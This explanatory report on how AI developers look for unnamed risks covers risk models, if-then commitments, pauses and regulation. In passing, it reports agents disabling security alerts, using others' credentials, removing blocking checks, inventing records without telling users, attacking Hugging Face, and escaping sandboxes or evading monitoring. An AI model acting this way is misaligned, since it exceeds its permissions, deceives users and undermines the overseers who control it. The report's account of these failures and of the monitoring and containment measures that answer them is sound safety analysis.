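Fixed tests give every model the same tasks, so they are good for comparing models and noticing when a known problem returns. But they cover only failures that someone has already identified, and they become less useful as models learn to recognise the tests. OpenAI notes that a test environment one generation of models found realistic may look artificial to the next. Deployment Simulation has the same problem when another model has to invent tool responses, because an inconsistency can show the tested model that it is in a simulation.

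OpenAI also monitors what models do during training and in real work. During reinforcement learning, it tracks how often its monitors flag misbehaviour, and it may change or pause a training run because of them. It monitors its staff's use of agents too. In one case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent took this to include security alerts and turned them off. Real use can reveal misunderstandings that a test designer would be unlikely to think of. But models are hard to compare this way because they do different work for different people, and safeguards that block an action also hide what the model would have done next.

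OpenAI uses *auditor agents* to look for failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. These are AI systems, given a lot of computing power, that try to make another model misbehave. An auditor changes the task or the environment, observes the model's response and adjusts its next attempt. Auditors have found models using other people's login details to finish a task, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost data without telling the user.

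An auditor can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will occur, because the auditor searches for conditions that produce the failure. A failure that appears on the thousandth attempt might depend on a situation that no user will encounter, or on one that arises every day in some offices. OpenAI turns confirmed findings into fixed tests, which can show whether the next model does better in the same situation. To estimate how many users will see the failure, the developer also needs to know how often that situation arises in real use.

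## How can developers look for risks that nobody has named?

A fixed test can only measure a danger that someone has thought of. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update passed its tests in April 2025 partly because none of them measured sycophancy. To test for a new danger, developers first need a hypothesis about what might go wrong. Engineers, insurers and security specialists have methods for producing one.

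### Lists and threat models

The simplest method is to consult a *risk taxonomy*, a list of dangers sorted into categories, and check which could apply to a new model. This lets developers benefit from what others have already learned. The AI Risk Repository is one example. Another, the MITRE ATLAS matrix, covers attacks on AI systems at each stage of their life cycle.

Comparing a company's plans with a list of known risks can reveal gaps. Ziosi and colleagues found that many developers' safety policies concentrate on what models can do and tend to do, and pay less attention to the tools, access and settings that people give the models. But they also cite Koessler and Schuett (2023), who warn that taxonomies take a long time to build and can seem more complete than they are. A list of known risks rarely contains a new one, though a broad heading such as "interactions between agents" may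 lead someone to ask what 1,000 copies of a model could do together.

*Threat modelling* examines one danger in more detail. In computer security, specialists take the attacker's point of view and ask what is worth stealing, where the system trusts outsiders, and how someone could abuse that trust. In AI, the term often means working out how an AI system could harm the outside world. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta starts from a catastrophic outcome, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, then maps the ways it could come about and the abilities a model would need. The company can test for each of those abilities, but the search starts from an outcome that someone has already named.

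### Methods from engineering

Engineers often start from how a system should work and ask how it could deviate. In a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each feature of a system, then looks for causes and consequences. For a test in which many AI agents should each work alone, the questions might include these:

| Guideword | Feature | Question |
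|---|---|---|
| No | Isolation | What if the barrier between the agents isn't working? |
| More | Communication | What if the agents exchange more information than we intended? |
| Less | Monitoring | What if we can see less of their activity than we think? |

The second question describes what happened before the attack on Hugging Face, but it is easy to pick out the right question afterwards. A system with 20 components, five features per component and three guidewords produces 300 questions, and the team has to decide which ones deserve an expensive test.

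*Failure mode and effects analysis* divides a system into parts and asks how each could fail, what would follow, and what would prevent it. If a team had listed the boundary around the models as a part before Anthropic's misconfigured cybersecurity tests of 2026, and noted that it could be missing, they would have had a reason to check it. A *fishbone diagram* starts from a bad outcome and works back to its possible causes. Koessler and Schuett consider it useful when much is uncertain but poorly suited to risks with complex interactions, such as competition between companies.

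Engineers designed these methods for machines with a limited purpose and known parts. Nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model, and its network doesn't divide neatly into components with separate functions. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) have proposed an adaptation that traces paths from a model's abilities, knowledge and access to harm, and also works backwards from possible harms. Ziosi and colleagues judge that use of these methods on the most advanced AI is still limited, so the case for them rests mainly on their record in other industries.

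### Open-ended red-teaming

Most red-teamers look for a danger that the developer has specified. In open-ended red-teaming, testers explore the model freely and report anything that seems wrong. Their reports can be vague hunches. For example, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite some testers' unease. To use such hunches, a developer needs a rule for following them up, such as delaying the release until someone has turned the hunch into a test.

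Developers can use AI systems to widen the search, as OpenAI does with its auditor agents and its automated search through simulated replies. But an automated searcher may miss some risks too, especially if it resembles the model it is examining and treats the same odd behaviour as normal.

### Incidents and near misses

Developers can also draw hypotheses from real failures. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collect reports of harm involving AI. Many such databases depend on voluntary reports, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that these may favour events that attract attention over those that are most likely or most severe. If people reported half of all dramatic failures but only 1% of dull ones, a dull failure that happened 50 times as often as a dramatic one would appear in the database equally often. Incident reports are therefore better evidence that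 a failure can happen than of how often it happens.

A database also contains only past incidents, so its users have to imagine each one with a more capable model, more copies or wider permissions. A chatbot that invents a refund policy misleads a customer, but an agent with access to the company's accounts could also pay the refunds.

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. OpenAI had one in early July 2026, when it discovered its agents' unauthorised messages shortly before the attack on Hugging Face. The near miss was evidence that one system had a security hole and that the agents would keep looking for ways to communicate, but repairing the hole addressed only the first problem.

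### Pairing stories with estimates

Lists and incident records favour familiar dangers. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, warn of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to assume that nothing worse can happen than what has happened before. *Scenario exercises* try to overcome this by having people imagine a possible future and work through its consequences. Carpenter and colleagues propose combining such exercises with the work of underwriters, who assess risks for insurers:

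1. An agency writes a detailed story about one catastrophe that AI could cause.
2. Underwriters estimate how likely the event is over a given period, and how large the losses would be if it happened.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters follow real events and update their estimates for those.
4. The agency combines the estimates for real and imagined events into a new estimate of the overall risk.
5. It publishes the story and the estimates.
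6. It writes another story and repeats the process, as long as another round seems worth the cost.

The US government already does something similar for terrorism. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive material over Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the time and the wind direction. With those details, insurers can work out which of their customers' buildings and workers the bomb would affect. But the exercise mainly covers losses, so it provides little evidence of how well underwriters can estimate the probability of an event that has never occurred.

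Carpenter and colleagues use a simple model to show what an analyst loses by not speculating. Let *λ* be the expected number of events of some kind per year and *ξ* the average loss from each, so that the expected annual loss is *λξ*. An analyst who relies on past events might still think of this one, with probability *π*. On average, that analyst underestimates the annual loss by

(1 − *π*)*λξ*

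An event that happens once a century on average and costs $10 billion has an expected loss of $100 million a year. If an analyst has a 30% chance of thinking of it, their estimate of expected losses will be too low by an average of $70 million a year, and other unimagined events will add to the shortfall.

The formula assumes that the underwriters' estimates are right on average. If the underwriters exaggerate, speculation could make the total less accurate. To reduce this risk, Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the writers and the underwriters independent. The underwriters can then give a frightening but implausible story a probability close to zero.

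The procedure has other weaknesses. Writers may keep returning to dramatic events or to those they understand best. Published stories could give criminals ideas, and a misaligned AI system might choose a plan that people have not described. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some stories private, though this would make them harder for outsiders to check.

Carpenter and colleagues report no trial of the procedure on AI, and say the best way to find out whether it is useful is to try it. Researchers could run a partial test fairly cheaply. One group would follow the procedure and another would write an ordinary list of risks. A year later, the researchers would count how many of that year's new kinds of incident each group had described. This would test the stories but not the estimated probabilities of rare catastrophes.

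### Imagined dangers and present harms

A story about a future catastrophe is hard to refute, because the fact that it hasn't happened yet proves little. It can also draw money and attention away from harms that are already happening, such as voice-cloning fraud and fake intimate images, and a vivid story may do this even if the evidence for it is weak.

Detail can make a story more convincing while making it less likely. If a scenario requires five events, and each has a 50% chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole scenario has about a 3% chance. A car bomb will almost certainly never explode at the exact corner in the Atlanta exercise. The story is useful because it represents a wider class of attacks, so the underwriters need to estimate the probability of that class. They also need to make sure the classes don't overlap, or they will count the same disaster twice.

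The main argument for imagining such events is that a risk left off the list counts as zero. In the $10 billion example, ignoring the event makes the estimate $100 million a year too low. Any nonzero estimate below $200 million would be closer to the truth than zero, but an estimate of $500 million would be further from it. This is a good reason to list a neglected risk, but not to give it a large estimate. Carpenter and colleagues likewise warn that a horrific imagined outcome shouldn't automatically lead to the most restrictive regulation.

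Researchers can also refute parts of a scenario. If it depends on agents messaging each other through a shared service, researchers can test whether they do. The scenario's writers can say in advance which results would make them abandon it. To protect work on present harms, a developer can set a fixed budget for speculation and assess current harms alongside speculative ones using the same estimates, so that the high probability of current harms raises their priority.

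### Numerical risk models

A numerical risk model divides a harm into factors that people can estimate separately. A very simple one is:

expected annual damage = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success

In this example, each factor is uncertain by a factor of ten from its lowest to its highest plausible value:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 30 | 100 | 300 |
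| Chance of success | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $3 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| Expected annual damage | $270,000 | $10 million | $270 million |

The highest result is a thousand times the lowest, but the result reaches either extreme only if all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and each tenfold range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the 90% range for the result is about 54-fold (assuming a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). But the errors may well be related, since someone who underestimates AI progress could put all three factors too low.

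Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine such models of cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Their models have four factors because they separate the number of attackers from the number of attempts each makes. They also divide each attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. They first estimate the damage with little or no use of AI, then estimate how each factor would change as AI systems score higher on two security benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. A computer repeatedly draws values from the estimated ranges to produce a distribution of possible damage.

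For one of the nine models, nine cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates using a version of the *Delphi method*, which questions a panel in rounds. They gave their estimates, discussed their main disagreements with a facilitator, and then estimated again. Researchers can also consult experts in this way to choose which risks to study. Murray and colleagues settled on their nine scenarios after several rounds of comments from four specialists.

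The panel disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their estimates also varied more for harder benchmark tasks, so the model's results are least certain for the most capable AI systems.

Questioning a panel about all nine risk models would take a lot of experts' time, so Murray and colleagues also used language models to simulate experts. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to the human ones, but they often predicted much smaller increases in quantities and were more confident, especially about highly capable AI. A human expert checked the simulated estimates for implausible values. The comparison with the panel covers only one scenario, so it is little evidence that the simulated experts are right about the other eight.

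In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated damage. The estimates rose considerably further for an AI that could reliably do every task in both benchmarks. All four factors contributed to the increase, and none was the most important in every scenario. AI seemed to help attackers most with getting into a system, running malicious code and causing damage once inside. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet. The models will also need harder benchmarks soon, because scores on Cybench rose quickly during 2025.

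Such a model can still show which factor is most worth investigating. Suppose the number of attempts is uncertain by a factor of two, the chance of success by a factor of ten, and the damage by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, the result is uncertain by a factor of about 14. Learning the exact damage would reduce this only to about 11, but learning the exact chance of success would reduce it to less than four. A developer who can fund only one study should therefore investigate how often attacks succeed.

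Comparisons can also be more reliable than totals. A safeguard that halves an attack's chance of success halves the expected damage, whether that is $270,000 or $270 million, unless attackers respond by trying more often or choosing richer targets. Experts can also use the model to find the source of a disagreement. Two people whose totals differ a hundredfold may disagree only about the number of attackers.

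### What developers commit to

Companies' published safety policies contain very little about searching for unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A policy got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 10% for barely acknowledging it, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for meeting the highest standard. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%.

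The criteria most relevant to unknown risks produced these results:

| Commitment | Scores |
|---|---|
| Look for previously unknown kinds of risk | Nine companies 0%, the other three at most 10% |
| Use risk modelling | Meta 41%, xAI 31%, the others 4 to 29% |
| Have a process for finding new kinds of risk after release | Meta and Cohere 50%, most others 10% or less |
| Add newly found risks to the company's risk models | Meta 75%, ten companies 10% or less |

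Amazon and G42 suggested that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks", but none of them described a process for finding new categories. Meta committed to running regular threat-modelling exercises and designing tests for any new scenarios they produce. But its process for adding new risks starts only when a model can carry out a whole threat scenario, so it may miss a model that makes one difficult step easier.

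These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more in practice. For example, OpenAI tries to find unnamed risks by using auditor agents and searching for unfamiliar misbehaviour, but its policy scored no more than 10% for committing to look for them. The scores also depend on judgement, although Stelling and colleagues published their reasons for each one. SaferAI had helped G42 write its policy, which came third overall. The assessment used Anthropic's policy from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026.

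A company can also stop an activity more easily if its policy doesn't require it. In an early version of its policy, OpenAI included a dedicated programme for identifying new categories of risk and acknowledged that its existing list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". Stelling and colleagues found no equivalent commitment in the later version they assessed.

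## What can be done before a risk is proven?

Methods for finding dangers that no one has named yet produce suspicions, and someone then has to decide what to do about them. This is the evidence dilemma again, since acting early may lock in the wrong remedy and the harm may happen before a later response.

David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what its effects will be. Once they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was lead in petrol. By the time its effects on health became a public issue, refiners and car makers had designed their fuels and engines around it.

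Collingridge, who did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem, advised decision-makers to prefer options whose errors they could detect early and correct cheaply. A rule that is easy to repeal needs much less evidence to justify it. For example, suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and would fully prevent a suspected danger. Without the safeguard, the danger, if real, would do $10 billion of damage in the coming year. Everyone will know by the end of that year whether it was real. A government that can drop the safeguard at that point should adopt it now if the danger has more than a 1% chance of being real. If the safeguard would stay in force for ten years regardless, the chance has to be above about 9%.

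### How much evidence is enough?

People who favour early action argue that some harms are irreversible and that proof may come only after the harm has occurred. Bommasani and colleagues defend a moderate version of this view. They accept evidence from modelling, simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other technologies, as well as from harms that have already occurred. They also warn that early choices can shape a technology for decades, as they did with the internet. But a badly chosen rule can also last for decades. The argument for early action can also seem to justify almost any restriction, even when the probability of harm is tiny, if the imagined harm is large enough.

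Others first want evidence of *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to what people can already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed this standard for openly available models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They found that research at the time was insufficient to measure marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The standard prevents governments from restricting AI for providing information that people can already find in any library. But the evidence it requires may take months to collect, as it did in the laboratory trial with beginners, and the tested models may be obsolete by then.

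The result also depends on what the new model is compared with. Suppose each of ten successive models makes an attack 20% more likely to succeed than the one before. A rule that allows increases of up to 25% over the previous model would permit all ten, although the tenth makes success about six times as likely as it was before the first. Comparing every model with the same fixed baseline avoids this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, gives the tools available in 2021 as an example of such a baseline.

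Bommasani and colleagues also recommend rules that produce evidence. Governments could collect reports of harm, give legal protection to outside testers and to employees who report dangers, and require developers to publish information about their safety practices. Such rules are useful whether or not a suspected danger turns out to be real. Developers hold most of the relevant evidence, so they would benefit if regulators needed proof before acting but could not require them to share what they know. But a company can disclose a danger without reducing it, and the information may come too late to prevent a harm that develops quickly.

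Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend investing in resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its exact form. They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few organisations, partly because that would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

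The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports part of their argument, since nobody had foreseen the form it took. Their expectation that AI will change society over decades looks less reliable in computer security, where AI-assisted attacks were already common in 2026. Resilience also takes time to build, and a government with a limited budget still needs a rough forecast to choose between spending on hospital computers and on disease surveillance.

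These positions conflict less when each is applied to the harms it suits. The World Internet Conference recommends rapid containment for harms that are frequent and spread quickly, and sustained monitoring for those that build up over years. For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends tests before release, thresholds set in advance, and a way to restore an earlier version or shut the system down. This division makes sense because how dangerous it is to wait depends mainly on whether anyone can repair the damage.

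### If-then commitments

An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a stated precaution if a model reaches a capability threshold. Nobody has to predict when that will happen, so people who expect it next year and people who expect it in ten years can agree on the same promise.

OpenAI's framework applies this idea to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets thresholds in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The levels for cybersecurity are as follows:

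| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI promises |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and use of valuable security flaws | Protect the model from theft, add safeguards against misuse before release, and guard against misbehaviour by the model itself in large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, and apply safeguards during development as well as after release |

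The promise to halt is limited because OpenAI may resume development once it has specified the safeguards and judged that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The framework does not quantify that standard. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Bengio and colleagues note that there is no established mechanism for validating such a decision before a release.

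OpenAI's framework covers only dangers that someone has already named and can measure. OpenAI removed persuasion in 2025 because persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and said it would manage the risk through other policies. Ziosi and colleagues argue that the safety practices of leading AI developers often fit poorly with established risk management. For example, established methods estimate how likely and how severe a harm is, while a capability threshold describes only what a model can do.

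#### From "High" to "Critical"

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. When it warned on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra two days later.

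The commitment did change how the company acted. In mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a significant number of jobs involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to every internal use of Astra with tools. For the public release, it limited access to the most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

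But only 27 days passed between the first warning and the release. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. In August 2026, when Astra may have reached that level, OpenAI was still planning a revision. The seven months between High and Critical were too short to develop standards slowly, so OpenAI had to decide much of what Critical would require while preparing the model for release.

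#### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused parts of its work several times after the attack on Hugging Face:

| What OpenAI paused | What led to the pause | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The attack on Hugging Face | Different lengths, as OpenAI reviewed each kind of run |
| Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks |
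| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The attack and the possible Critical rating | Until 28 August |
| Training and internal use of its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet on 20 September | 11 days |

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026).

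The if-then commitment explains only some of these decisions. Astra was not involved in the July attack, and below the Critical level the framework calls for protection against a misbehaving model mainly in large-scale internal use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. OpenAI's monitoring had focused on internal use and its main training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, it already had adequate safeguards but misjudged where they were needed.

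After a first round of repairs, OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, but 23 days later a model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training and had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services. These let them escape, move between systems, reach the internet and communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

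The pauses therefore had practical results, but OpenAI alone decided when it had done enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found further weaknesses during a pilot review. One weakness could have let agents exclude hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

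#### When competitors don't make the same promise

Under its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this unconditional pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

There is a reasonable case for this change. If a careful company stops and a careless one continues, the dangerous model still gets built and the careful company has less influence over what happens next, so a pause might reduce safety. But every company can make this argument about its competitors. Competitors are also most likely to be close behind when progress is fast, which is when safeguards are most likely to be late. The exception could therefore release Anthropic from its promise in the circumstances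 the promise was meant for.

OpenAI's framework has a narrower exception, which lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions limit how far standards can fall, but OpenAI still judges whether it has met them.

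The record from 2026 suggests that if-then commitments can make a company prepare and delay a release, at least for a few weeks. There is little evidence that a voluntary commitment would make a company hold back a valuable model for a year while its competitors continued. A law that applied the same thresholds to every developer would remove part of the reason for backing out, though it might not bind developers in other countries.

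### Precautions that don't need an exact forecast

Some precautions work even if nobody knows when a danger will appear or what form it will take, because they limit the harm a mistake can do or help people correct it sooner.

#### Releasing a model in stages

A *staged release* gives a model to a small group first and widens access later. While few people depend on the model, the developer can watch for problems and can still change or withdraw it easily. Collingridge recommended this kind of decision. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities, and planned to extend it to more defenders later.

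In November, OpenAI also limited GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, to selected customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. Mozilla had begun to release fixes. The figure comes from OpenAI, but Mozilla's involvement makes it more credible than a benchmark score.

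A small release is a poor guide to how the public will behave. Vetted security researchers have little reason to attempt fraud, and a few hundred careful users may never encounter a failure that millions would find within days. A staged release also works only if the developer acts on what it learns. In 2025, OpenAI tested its sycophantic GPT-4o update on a small group of users but took their approval as a good sign.

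#### Using several layers of protection

*Defence in depth* means using several safeguards so that one can work when another fails. Bengio and colleagues compare it to controlling an infectious disease with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which is fully effective alone.

Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose a separate filter blocked 90% of the 8.5% that Astra didn't refuse. If the two layers failed independently, about 0.85% of requests would succeed. An attacker who could try 100 times would still have about a 57% chance of succeeding at least once, but if the developer closed the account after ten suspicious requests, the chance would fall to about 8%.

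The layers may not fail independently, though. If the same trick deceives both the model and the filter, the filter adds no protection and 8.5% of requests succeed. Layers of different kinds are less likely to share a weakness. For example, a trick with words may defeat two language models, but it won't get a model onto the internet from a computer with no network connection. OpenAI concluded from the July attack that it should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models. Bengio and colleagues add that layered safeguards protect less against systemic risks such as the loss of jobs, which can come from AI that works as its makers intended.

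Layers of safeguards also have drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring of training and testing adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Its safeguards for Astra sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

#### Noticing misbehaviour and stopping it

Monitoring can catch a failure that nobody specifically predicted if it resembles something the monitor looks for. OpenAI's system searches for broad kinds of behaviour, such as unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators.

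IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reports that OpenAI has built a control that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. People take longer to give that order. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, the system should send an alert within 30 minutes of surfacing a serious problem, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to check whether it is a false alarm before they should pause the work. Agents could therefore continue for up to an hour. That is still much better than in July, when OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to link it to its own agents.

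A developer can also withdraw a model after release, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic update. But this becomes harder as more people rely on the model. Hospitals that had rebuilt their record systems around an agent, for example, would need a replacement if it were withdrawn. Keeping an older version available makes withdrawal less disruptive, so users are less likely to resist it.

#### Reporting incidents

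A developer that learns of a failure elsewhere can check its own systems before they fail in the same way. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting harm after release, and note that existing authorities may be able to deal with many of the reported problems without new powers over AI. For instance, a financial regulator that learned of an agent making unauthorised payments could act under the rules it already has.

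The World Internet Conference assessed how ready 24 countries were to manage risks from the most advanced AI, using public information up to August 2026. It found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Reporting also depends on someone noticing the incident. After July, OpenAI reviewed its models' earlier activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A duty to report incidents without a duty to look for them might have produced far fewer reports. It could even discourage a company from looking, if only the incidents it found brought bad publicity.

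#### Preparing the rest of society

Fixing a software flaw protects people from every attacker who would have exploited it, with any AI model or none. The fix is still useful if AI progresses more slowly than forecast, because human hackers exploit the same flaws.

Finding a flaw does not protect users until they have a corrected version of the software. While testing its defences during the September pause, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, which many websites use to compress data. According to The Straits Times, Brotli's developers had corrected the cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew that it affected security. They did not release a new version at the time, so users of the published one remained exposed for months.

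AI can also find software flaws faster than people can repair them. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to help develop working attacks on 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. It sent the kernel's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed repairs. If freely available models are about seven months behind the leading ones, the maintainers would have to handle roughly 43 of these findings a month to finish before such a model might find the same flaws. Everyone who runs Linux would then have to install the repairs.

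Similar preparation is possible for other dangers. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA can stop a dangerous order whether or not AI helped the buyer. Bengio and colleagues also mention controls on the chemicals and other materials that a biological attack would need. Banks can delay unusual transfers, which gives a victim time to discover that the caller's voice was cloned. These measures can be taken without a forecast of the next model, as long as someone has recognised the general kind of harm.

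### Why open-weight models are different

Several of these precautions depend on the developer keeping control of the model. When anyone can download the weights, that control largely ends:

| Precaution | Model on the developer's computers | Model that anyone can download |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The developer can widen or narrow access | Staging is possible only before the weights are public |
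| Trained refusals | Users cannot alter the weights | Users can often remove refusals with further training |
| Filters and monitoring | The developer runs them on every request | Users can leave them out |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | Existing copies keep working |
| Incident reporting | The developer can examine its records | Reports depend on users, victims and investigators |
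| Software repairs and DNA screening | These work | These work equally well |

An open-weight release is therefore hard to reverse, so by the argument at the start of this section it calls for stronger evidence of safety than a release the developer can undo. The forecast is also harder, because the developer needs to know what people will be able to do with the weights years later, using tools that don't exist yet. If it kept control of the model, it would only need to know what the model can do until the next review.

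Open weights also let researchers examine a model's internal workings, hospitals run it without sending patients' data to another company, and small firms adapt it cheaply. Much of the research on warning signs and sudden abilities used models with public weights. A ban on open-weight models would stop this work along with the misuse, and would be hard to enforce across borders.

Developers of open-weight models can still take some precautions. They can offer a model through their own service for several months before publishing the weights, or publish only models much less capable than the best ones. They can also remove dangerous material from the training data, which leaves less harmful knowledge for anyone to recover. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach by filtering material relevant to biological threats out of the pre-training data for models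 with 6.9 billion parameters. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material, far more than models with safeguards added after pre-training. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. The method also suits knowledge better than general skills, since a developer can't remove the ability to hack while keeping the ability to program well.

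### Legal duties that cover unlisted risks

A law that lists each danger it covers will miss the ones lawmakers didn't foresee. The European Union's AI Act deals with this partly by requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*. The Act defines these as risks that arise from a model's most advanced capabilities, significantly affect the EU market, and can spread widely. They may affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Because the definition doesn't depend on a fixed list, it can cover a newly discovered danger without an amendment.

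The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger, so the European Commission can also designate models below this threshold and change the threshold itself.

A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, sets out how companies can comply. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They are also asked to search for other systemic risks that their models might cause. Searching for unlisted risks is therefore part of a company's legal compliance, whereas the voluntary safety policies of 2025 mostly left it out. The Act also requires these providers to track and report serious incidents.

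The EU AI Act's basic duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed separate rules for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and medical devices until December 2027 and August 2028. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them. The fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million.

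The same Act shows how long it can take to update a list of prohibitions. Its first prohibitions have applied since February 2025, but they did not name "nudify" apps, although surveys had already recorded many victims of fake intimate images. The Omnibus added a ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, 22 months after the first prohibitions. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and that companies can face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

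The new ban covers more than apps made for this purpose. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a provider can break the law if its general image tool foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material without significant technical changes, and lacks adequate safeguards. The safeguards must reflect the state of the art and correct misuse that people observe or report. A filter that was adequate at release may therefore become inadequate when users find a way round it, even if the law's wording stays the same.

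A weakness of general duties is that companies and regulators may disagree about what was foreseeable. A provider might argue that nobody could have expected agents in an isolated test to attack another company. That argument would be much harder to make after July 2026. Each public incident makes it clearer what the duty covers, but the first victims of a new kind of failure may get little protection from it.

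Enforcement was still in its early stages at the end of 2026. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Three civil society groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, urged EU leaders to go beyond questions if necessary, first by evaluating the models and then by imposing fines or removing the models from the market.

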